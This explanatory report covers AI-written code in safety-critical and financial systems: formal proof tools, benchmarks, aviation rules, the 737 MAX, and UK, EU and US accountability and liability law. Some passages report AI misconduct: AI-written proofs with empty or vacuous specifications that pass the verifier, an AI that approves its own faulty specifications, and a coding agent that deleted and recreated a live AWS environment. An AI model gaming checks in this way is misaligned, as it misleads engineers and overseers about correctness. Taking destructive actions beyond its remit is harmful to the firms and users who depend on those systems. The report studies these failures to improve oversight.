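If a programmer had read "four hours" as fixed blocks starting at midnight, the proof of the second obligation would fail, because at 4.10 a bolus from 3.50 would count towards the sum in the invariant but not towards T. This would expose the error even if nobody had thought to test those two times.

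The fifth obligation catches errors between functions. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) show a procedure that replaces one letter in a five-letter string. The tool proves the precondition for a call with position 2 but reports a problem at the next call, which uses position 10. If a nurse sets the pump's clock back an hour, recent boluses will have timestamps in the future. The calling code cannot rule this out, so the proof fails until someone decides what the pump should do.

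The AI can write the invariant without anyone having to read it, since a wrong invariant only makes a proof obligation fail. People still have to read the precondition and postcondition, because the checker takes them as given.

Most of this work uses one of four languages. SPARK is a restricted form of the Ada language used in aircraft and defence systems, and companies such as NVIDIA use it for critical software. Dafny is a language built for proof that compiles to Python, Java or C++. Verus adds contracts to Rust. In all three, automatic solvers try to prove the obligations, and the programmer adds hints where they fail. In Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use, the author builds the proof and a small core program checks each step. Lean best fits the idea of a small, trusted checker, because the other three rely on large solvers that could themselves contain errors.

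### FORGE: proofs for code in an ordinary language

Safety-critical firms seldom write products in Dafny or Lean. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE to obtain proofs about AI-written Java. It works in a loop:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller from numbered requirements, under rules that keep the code in a simple, regular shape.
2. Conventional tools turn the Java into a model of the controller's modes and the transitions between them.
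3. The tools then write formal descriptions for three verifiers. Dafny checks the contract of each transition, FDR4 searches for states in which the controller gets stuck, and Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts always hold.
4. Each failure becomes a correction instruction for the model, and the loop starts again.

The team ran FORGE five times on each of three controllers taken from published robotics work.

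| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 2 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 2 or 3 |
| Robot that searches for a gas leak | 81 | 618 | 2 or 3 |

All 15 runs in which the model saw the verifiers' results ended with code that passed all three verifiers. The tools took at most 15 minutes per run, not counting the model's writing time. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed. In another 15 runs, the model saw compiler errors and similar messages but not the verifiers' results, and at least one verifier rejected the final code each time. The successes therefore depended on the verifiers' feedback.

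The three verifiers also caught different faults. In one version of the gas robot, the final mode was empty. Dafny and FDR4 accepted it, but Isabelle reported that nothing could happen in that mode.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither shown that the extracted model means the same as the Java nor qualified the tools. They also note that all three controllers are of one type, from the robotics setting for which the tools were tuned, and that they used only Claude. The traceability check finds requirements that the code omits but not ones it implements wrongly. They offer the output as evidence for an engineer to review, not "to be trusted unexamined".

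FORGE derives its Dafny contracts from the Java, so if the model wrote 10 metres where the requirement was 100, the contract would probably specify 10 as well and the proof would pass. To catch such errors, an engineer would have to write the contracts from the requirements.

### How often AI can write the proofs

Success rates on proof benchmarks have risen very quickly. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) lists the best early results on several of these benchmarks. *Maestro* (2026) reports the results of newer Claude models used as ordinary coding agents, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the verifier's error messages to repair its own proofs. The table combines figures from all three.

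| Benchmark | What the AI must do | Early best result | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | Restore missing hints such as invariants | 68% | 93% |
| Verina, 189 functions in Lean | Write the code and the proof | 3% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classic algorithms in Lean | Write the code and the proof | 12% | 90% |

The gains come partly from better test conditions. The 3 per cent result on Verina came from a single attempt without tools, whereas the newer agents could run the checker and correct their mistakes. A firm would also use them this way.

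Results are lower on larger programs. Li and Wang gave eight agents 159 existing Rust programs, translated automatically into Lean, with human-written specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0 per cent overall, with 89.2 per cent of the smaller programs and 50.0 per cent of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. The next best agent, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5, about a year older than Opus 5.5, proved 3.8 per cent.

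*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects of several modules, in which changing one function can break proofs elsewhere. The best agent completed 27 of 43 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. The agents tended to try to prove each claim separately, even though the harder projects needed shared groundwork.

There is less evidence on SPARK itself. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote correct SPARK annotations in 50.7 per cent of cases, but that model is now old. In Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, a newer agent repaired the proofs of an existing SPARK library in about an hour after being given a few hints, but the code already contained a specification and much of the reasoning for its correctness.

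An AdaCore engineer had less success with a component of OpenUxAS, an open-source platform for unmanned vehicles that has no rigorous requirements. An agent translated the C++ into SPARK, but the automatic proof did not get "very far". Both trials are anecdotes, though they suggest AI does well at proof when someone has already worked out what to prove.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest formal verification project on real software, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's agents finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem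 in 11 days, and Axiom Math's agents finished one of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. These results suggest that labour will soon stop being the main cost of writing proofs.

### What aviation accepts in place of tests

Aviation accepts formal proof as evidence under DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C. DO-333 requires a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a sound method, meaning one that never reports a claim as proved when it might be false. The developer must also justify every assumption behind the proof. These rules concern the method and its assumptions, so they apply whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

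| Usual check under DO-178C | Can proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Review of the source code against its low-level requirements | Yes |
| Tests of each unit against its low-level requirements | Yes, if the developer shows that the compiled program keeps the proved property |
| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | Yes, for code verified by proof, but other checks take its place |
| Tests on the actual flight computer | No |

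A proof does not run the code, so it produces no coverage figures. DO-333 therefore requires other evidence that nothing is missing or superfluous. The developer must show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, that data flows only where the design intends, and that the program contains no dead code.

The condition about compiled programs exists because engineers usually prove the source code correct, and a compiler could introduce an error afterwards. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents one way around this, which is to prove the machine code correct directly, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler.

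If the prover replaces unit tests, the firm has to qualify it as a checking tool, at TQL-5 or TQL-4. For a dose limiter or a flight control function, the best way to use AI-written code that the aviation rules now allow is probably to formally prove the code and test it on the real hardware.

### Proofs of the wrong claim

A proof can succeed because the specification is too weak. If the engineer changes the limiter's postcondition from granting a bolus exactly when S + V ≤ L to granting one only when S + V ≤ L, a function that refuses every request satisfies it. That function can never cause an overdose, but it leaves the patient in pain.

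An impossible precondition is worse, because any claim can be proved from it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that had to formalise the false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. Similarly, if the pump's precondition required the limit to be both above 10 and below 5, a prover would accept any code.

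AI-written proofs often prove very little. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues reproduced a published method for generating verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of its solutions to one set of simple tasks, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition. Only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. A postcondition without such a reference can still be meaningful, but verifying a function that has no postcondition proves little beyond the fact that it runs and stops.

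Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which requires that reference. Of the samples with every part verified, 11.5 per cent failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another. Some of the failures could be due to faulty tests or translations, and others to specifications that did not capture the task. A regulated firm that accepted AI-written specifications without reading them should expect some of its proved functions to be wrong.

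An AI reviewer catches only some of the errors in AI-written specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), 191 of the 527 specifications that compiled disagreed with test cases, and the model that wrote them approved 49 of the 191 when acting as judge. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) separates "weak" specifications, which are too loose to expose a bug, from "misled" ones, which follow the faulty code, like a test whose expected result came from the program.

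### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software can also do exactly what a careful team asked for and still kill people. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

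In October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a faulty reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight led to a second crash. The two accidents killed 346 people.

A simplified contract for the function shows what proof could have done. Let a be the reading from the selected sensor and a_max the threshold:

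MCAS commands nose-down exactly when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and a > a_max.

A prover would have accepted code that met this contract for every value of a, including a reading that was 21 degrees wrong. The contract also satisfies DO-333's rule on completeness, since every reading has a specified response. The error was in the design, which let readings from one sensor repeatedly move a powerful control surface, and in Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation.

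Supporters of proof can fairly reply that writing a contract might have exposed the problem. If an engineer had added the precondition that `a` equals the true angle, every caller would have had to establish it, which is impossible in a system with one sensor. An attempt to prove that MCAS never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter would also have failed, because each activation could add to the last. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. An engineer could state and prove each of these properties, but someone first has to think of them. The pump specification likewise left out a necessary property, protection against basal overdose.

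### Hardware, timing and rounding

A proof also depends on a mathematical model of the machine, so it cannot show that the pump's motor stops when the code sends the stop command, or that the memory chip returns the number the program stored. The no-crash results for the 123 libraries hold only for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

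Specifications often omit time limits too, and in a pump, a correct refusal is useless if it arrives after the motor has started. Breen and colleagues tested an agent on 200 easy and medium programming-contest tasks. The verifier accepted 127 of its solutions, but only 38 of those passed the original tests. The other 89 gave no wrong answers but took too long or used too much memory, partly because the agent had chosen methods that were easy to prove but slow to run, and partly because of the translation from Dafny to Python.

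Some proofs also ignore the rounding in computer arithmetic. Li and Wang's tools treat stored decimal numbers as exact fractions or real numbers, because the underlying translator has no model of rounding. In common floating-point arithmetic, 0.2 + 0.1 comes out very slightly above 0.3. A limiter that uses it would refuse a bolus of 0.1 millilitres when the patient has had 0.2 and the limit is 0.3. The requirement allows that bolus, and one could prove with exact numbers that the pump grants it. An engineer can avoid this error by storing doses as whole numbers of microlitres. Testing the real pump with a request that brings the total exactly to the limit would also reveal it.

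### Reading the specification instead of the code

Advocates of proof accept that a person must check the specification, but argue that a short specification is much easier to read than long code. This is true for the dose limiter, because its contract takes a few lines and a pharmacist could confirm it in plain English. Li and Wang's benchmark gives averages for a wider range of programs.

| Kind of program | Lines of Rust | Lines of specification | Specification as a share of the code |
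|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 316 | 101 | 32% |
| Cryptography | 109 | 38 | 35% |
| Graph algorithms | 211 | 134 | 64% |
| Operations on multi-dimensional arrays (tensors) | 40 | 76 | 190% |
| All 159 programs | 171 | 87 | 51% |

On average, then, a reviewer who reads the specification instead of the code reads half as many lines. At 300 lines an hour, that saves about 17 minutes per program. The saving may be smaller, because a line of mathematical specification is usually denser than a line of code and few engineers read Lean fluently. The ratio is similar for seL4, an operating system core that Tolmach and Klaus cite as a landmark example of full proof. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers reported a top-level specification of about 4,900 lines.

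Much shorter specifications exist, but they guarantee much less. "The program never crashes" can be specified for any program, and a limiter that uses the wrong limit would still satisfy it. A specification that fully describes behaviour gets longer as the behaviour gets more complex, so proof does not make a whole pump program quick to review. Reading the specification mainly helps because the reviewer can concentrate on whether the rules are right without having to follow how the code works.

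People also miss errors in specifications. Ye and colleagues reviewed every definition in their benchmark by hand, but they still found several mistakes when they let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it. A firm can run a similar check by asking an agent to prove that no code could satisfy its specification.

It can also test the contract with examples before anyone writes code. *VerusEval* (2026) uses valid inputs with the right output, valid inputs with a wrong output, and invalid inputs. For the limiter, the engineer can reuse the awkward cases the test writer has already checked with whoever wrote the requirement. For a request at 4.10 after a full dose at 3.50, the contract should accept "refuse" and reject "grant". A record with a bolus dated in the future should fail the precondition.

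## Who answers for the code

If everyone forgets to specify a rule that protects patients, a proof won't catch the omission, and review and testing often won't either. When such an error causes harm, someone has to answer for it. Some people think a named person must understand the code well enough to defend it. Others think it is enough for the firm to be accountable for what the code does, however the firm came to trust it.

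The disagreement is clearest in finance, where supervisors judge a firm's controls rather than approve its programs. Suppose a bank caps overdraft fees at £20 per calendar month, and an agent rewrites the fee program so that it resets each customer's running total on the statement date, the 15th. If a customer has paid £20 by the 14th, the bank can then charge another £20 before the month ends. If that happens to 50,000 customers, the bank overcharges them £1 million in total.

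People who want a named person to understand the code would say that the bank released a calculation nobody could explain. They would expect an engineer who could explain it to an examiner line by line. People who focus on the result would say that the bank overcharged its customers and its controls failed to stop it, which would be just as bad if an employee had written the program. They would ask for an alarm whenever a customer's monthly fees pass £20, a quick way to return to the old program, and a plan for refunds.

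The alarm is a good control because it could catch the error on the first day, even if nobody had read the code. But it relies on the bank being able to state a simple limit that no correct program would exceed, and to pay the money back. A pump maker could build a similar alarm for overdoses, but it couldn't undo the harm to a patient.

### What British supervisors expect

The UK has no special rules for AI in finance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, applies its existing rules to AI. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports this approach over new AI regimes.

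Firms had found it hard to work out what the existing rules meant for AI, and a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its testing schemes. The guidance concentrates on the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). None of these areas is software development, so a bank has to work out for itself how the guidance applies to an AI-written fee program.

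The guidance warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), and this warning readily applies to AI-written code. If nobody at the bank can change the fee program without one supplier's model, an outage at that supplier could delay fixing an error that costs customers money every day.

David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers. Other lawyers expect the FCA to act against failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If both views are right, firms may face enforcement before they know what standard they must meet.

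The accountability Rundle has in mind comes from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager at a British financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime therefore makes a named person accountable but does not require that person to read code.

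The FCA's view is that AI does not reduce this responsibility, even where the firm outsources the system, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). The FCA has also consulted on whether each firm should assign responsibility for AI to a particular senior manager, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to study the future of AI in retail finance, left the regime unchanged, but A&O Shearman expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

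That clarification would matter for coding agents. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the review's scale of autonomy, which runs from people operating a tool to people setting boundaries and overseeing what agents produce. Developers have moved along this scale quickly. An engineer who accepts a suggested line is operating a tool, while one who merges an agent's finished module after the tests pass is closer to an overseer.

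### The fine for TSB's chief information officer

A case from before AI coding shows what "reasonable steps" can mean for software that the manager did not write. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a sister company, SABIS, had built and would run. The platform failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022.

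In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Before the move, SABIS had assured TSB in writing about its readiness. The regulator criticised Abarca for not doing enough to establish that SABIS really was ready, rather than for failing to find a bug.

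A manager who approves a release because an agent reports that all tests pass is in a similar and perhaps weaker position, because SABIS was a company that could be held to its word. The manager would need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a comparison of old and new fees on last year's accounts. *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, from the law firm Kennedys, similarly advises that a firm should be able to show who owns a process that uses AI, who approved it before deployment, and what controls apply, including control over changes.

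The case supports the accountability view, since Abarca answered for the result without having written or read the code. But it also limits that view, because a manager cannot tell whether a supplier's assurance is good enough without advice from people who understand the system. A bank where nobody understands the fee program will therefore struggle to show that its managers took reasonable steps.

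### Doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). EASA has likewise warned that a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

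This is awkward for a bank that planned to rely on human review of AI-written code. The officials have some support, because there are signs that reviewers look less closely as their workload grows.

Opponents of AI-written code can argue that if a tired reviewer adds little, the bank could give reviewers less to read instead of relying less on review. Accountability also works mostly after an error has occurred. The threat of a fine gives managers a reason to build better controls, but it does not help them identify which controls would have caught the statement-date error.

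Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that by October 2026, bank supervisors in the United States and Europe were directly scrutinising AI agents, along with cyber safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. Recovery is perhaps the most useful of these concerns for a coding agent, because a bank can test whether it can restore the previous day's fee program within an hour much more easily than it can test how well its reviewers were concentrating.

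### What EU law requires before a bank changes its software

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. It gives a firm's management body the ultimate responsibility for technology risk. It also requires the firm to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to its systems. A supplementary regulation from 2024 gives the details. For a bank in the EU with the same overdraft program, they would work roughly like this:

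| What the rules require | What it means for the overdraft program |
|---|---|
| Test and approve a system before use, with more testing for more critical business processes | Testers work out fees from the published tariff, including for customers whose statement date falls in mid-month |
| Review the source code, with both static and dynamic testing | An analyser searches the code for faults, and the team runs the program on sample accounts |
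| Keep those who approve a change independent of those who request and implement it | The engineer who prompted the agent cannot approve the result |
| Document the purpose, scope and expected outcome of the change | The record says that no customer's fees should change, and someone checks whether they did |
| Prepare a way to abort the change or recover from it | The old program stays ready to run |
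| Assess and approve emergency changes after the event | If an agent repairs a fault at night, people examine the repair the next day |

The rule on independent approval is the easiest to break with AI coding. When a person writes the code, someone else reviews it by default. Under DORA's rule, an engineer who prompts an agent has requested and implemented the change, so the bank needs a second person to approve it. But the engineer may feel like a reviewer of the agent's work and approve it in good faith.

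The rule on source code requires reviews that cover static and dynamic testing but does not explicitly require a person to read every line, so it leaves the main disagreement open. A bank could plausibly satisfy it with analysers, tests and some human reading, in proportion to the risk. The rules also cover software that staff develop outside the IT department, again in proportion to the risk. If someone in the fees team asks a chatbot for a small program that calculates refunds, the bank has to apply the same rules to that program.

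Under DORA, firms should also analyse and test outside software before they deploy it, including open-source code where feasible. DORA has no category for code from a language model. It makes most sense to treat such code as the bank's own, because the bank asked for it and nobody else maintains it.

### What US guidance covers

US bank regulators have long issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused quantitative models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a revised version that offers banks little help with AI-written code. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so it does not cover how to validate a coding assistant. Its definition of a model also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, such as the overdraft program.

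The guidance applies to an AI-written program that forecasts loan losses, because the program uses statistics to produce an estimate. Under the guidance, which is not legally binding, people who did not develop the model should challenge its assumptions, whether a person or AI wrote the code. For other software, examiners rely on general expectations for technology, such as those in the federal examination handbook's booklet on developing and maintaining systems.

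Poor control over a software change can have serious consequences. In July 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function, which was still present on the missed server. On 1 August the old function sent orders for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

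The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million after finding that no second technician had checked the installation and that no written procedure required such a check. People wrote all of this code, and the new part may well have been correct. The regulator did not need to decide whether any one engineer understood it, because the firm lacked controls that would have limited the damage. The case is a clear example of the accountability view, and the same reasoning would apply if an agent had done the installation.

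### A developer who can stand behind the code

Testers have made the strongest recent case for understanding the code. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026) appeared in the magazine of the World Federation of Exchanges but does not state the federation's policy. Bulda and Degtiarenko work for Exactpro, which tests software for financial firms. They consider vibe coding irrelevant to regulated finance because the person doing it can't judge the code and so isn't presumed accountable for it. They are concerned with professional developers who let AI write much or most of their code.

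Their condition is that developers should not produce code faster than they can consciously review every element and "fully stand behind it". A developer who reviews 300 lines an hour for four hours a day could therefore produce at most 1,200 lines a day, which an agent can write in minutes. A bank that met this condition would use only a small part of what agents can do. It would still gain from AI, because most programmers can't write anywhere near 1,200 sound lines a day by hand.

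Bulda and Degtiarenko also see a risk to the testers. When a developer replaces a formal specification with an informal request, the testers have no authoritative description of the system's intended behavior to check the results against. In the overdraft example, the published tariff mentions a calendar month, but the developer's prompt may only say "monthly". Testers who receive just the prompt cannot tell that the statement date is wrong. Bulda and Degtiarenko think developers can push their own work onto testers this way and then call them the bottleneck.

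CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, surveyed 200 technology leaders. Of these, 92 per cent expressed confidence in AI-written code, yet 81 per cent had seen more production problems linked to it. Only 12 per cent had a dedicated AI governance team. Asked who would be accountable for a disruptive incident, respondents gave answers ranging from the developer who committed the code to the chief technology officer.

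The 81 per cent figure is weak evidence that AI-written code is worse. Respondents gave their impressions rather than counts, and 52 per cent also said that AI had increased their software output. CloudBees and Exactpro both sell remedies. The answers about accountability matter more, because a firm that cannot say in advance who answers for an incident has a problem whether or not AI-written code is worse.

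They also worry about losing the knowledge needed to do the work by hand, or "collective forgetting", a term from a 2026 Cambridge report on AI in finance. In the overdraft case, the bank could refund customers by running the old calculation only if someone still knew what it was. On the accountability view, then, the firm needs people who understand the code, more to recover from errors than to prevent them.

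### Two failures involving AI

Public accounts of failures that clearly trace to AI-written code are still rare. One involves Moonwell, a lending service that runs on public blockchains. Moonwell isn't a regulated bank, but it lends against collateral as a bank does and has to value that collateral correctly.

In February 2026 Moonwell changed the way it priced cbETH, a token that represents a holding of the cryptocurrency ether. The token was worth about 1.12 ether, and an ether was worth about $1,960, so the right price was

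1.12 × $1,960 ≈ $2,200

The new code left out the multiplication and used 1.12 as the price in dollars. Loans that had been safely backed then appeared to have almost no collateral. Automated traders paid off small amounts of debt and took the borrowers' tokens in return. Moonwell reported that this left it with about $1.78 million in bad debt.

The public record of the code changes listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Moonwell's token holders had voted for the change. According to the crypto news site Cointelegraph, the team also had unit and integration tests and had commissioned an outside audit. The security auditor who drew attention to Claude's role said that a proper integration test against the live blockchain could have caught the pricing error. He added that an experienced human developer could have made the same mistake.

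The case is a real example of the same kind of error as the pump that reads millilitres as milligrams. A check on the final price would have exposed the error at once, because an overnight fall from $2,200 to $1.12 is implausible. Moonwell's risk manager cut borrowing limits soon after the error appeared, but correcting the price required another vote and a waiting period of several days. A bank that requires slow approval for every change has the same problem unless it prepares an emergency route, as DORA requires.

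The other failure happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose computing services many banks use. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS service for tracking costs had gone down for 13 hours in one region in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon normally requires a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it.

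Amazon disputed the headlines and blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Strictly, the failure came from an agent's action, not from AI-written code that engineers had frozen and shipped.

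The two sides disagree less than it seems. Amazon is right that permissions decide how much damage a mistake can do, and its critics are right that an agent makes a bad permission more dangerous, because a person about to delete a live system will probably stop to think. Either way, Amazon had to answer for the outage, and it responded by putting a second person back into the process.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

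Supervisors can fine a firm, but an injured person can seek compensation under product liability law. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have to write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, whether built into a device or supplied separately, a point the 1985 directive left open to argument.

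Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. If the AI-written clock-change function gives a patient one bolus too many after the clocks go forward, the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless, so the maker can't escape liability by showing that a skilled engineer read every line. It also can't escape liability by showing that no employee wrote the function, because it is liable for the whole pump.

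Three parts of the directive make records more valuable:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

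The last of these could matter most for AI-written code. The directive does not require anyone to understand the code, but a maker whose engineers cannot explain why the limiter stopped counting a dose will find it hard to rebut the presumption. A written design, a reason for each condition and a complete log of changes would give the maker evidence to show the court.

In its defence, the maker can argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That is unlikely to work for the clock change, since one test with a changed clock would have revealed it. Another defence covers defects that arose only after the sale, but not those that come from software updates under the maker's control. A maker that regenerates a module every few months therefore takes on a new risk each time.

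The pump maker might try to recover the cost of a claim from the company that supplied the language model. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a lawyer might argue that the generated code is such a component. But the pump maker asked for the code, chose to accept it and built it into the product, so it looks more like the maker's own work. No court has yet decided the question. In practice, the maker's contract with the supplier will probably settle which company bears the cost, and the patient can claim from the maker in either case.

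The directive offers far less to bank customers. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A customer who overpaid £20 would have to rely on the contract with the bank, or on a supervisor who orders refunds. This is one reason financial supervisors put so much weight on controls and managers' accountability.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

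A program can also be defective because it lets an attacker in. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It came into force in December 2024, and its obligations apply in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
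| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including secure design, technical documentation and security updates |

The Act excludes medical devices, type-approved cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. Among the sectors that use the safety standards, it therefore matters most for industrial control equipment. It also doesn't cover a bank's internal overdraft program, because the bank does not place it on the market, but it may cover an app that the bank distributes to customers.

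Suppose an AI agent writes the network code for a chemical plant's valve controller. The code does not check a length field in incoming messages, and an attacker uses this flaw to take control of the valve. Once the maker learns that someone is exploiting the flaw, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. These requirements are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

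AI-written code makes it harder to find every product that has a given vulnerability. The Act requires makers to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, so that they can find every product with a vulnerable library. Code that a model writes from scratch does not appear by name on the list because it is not a library. If agents have written slightly different versions of the same message reader for ten products, a search for the faulty code from one version may miss the other nine.

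The maker must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. During that period, the model that wrote the controller's code may become unavailable and the engineer who approved it may leave, but someone at the firm will still have to understand the code well enough to repair it safely.
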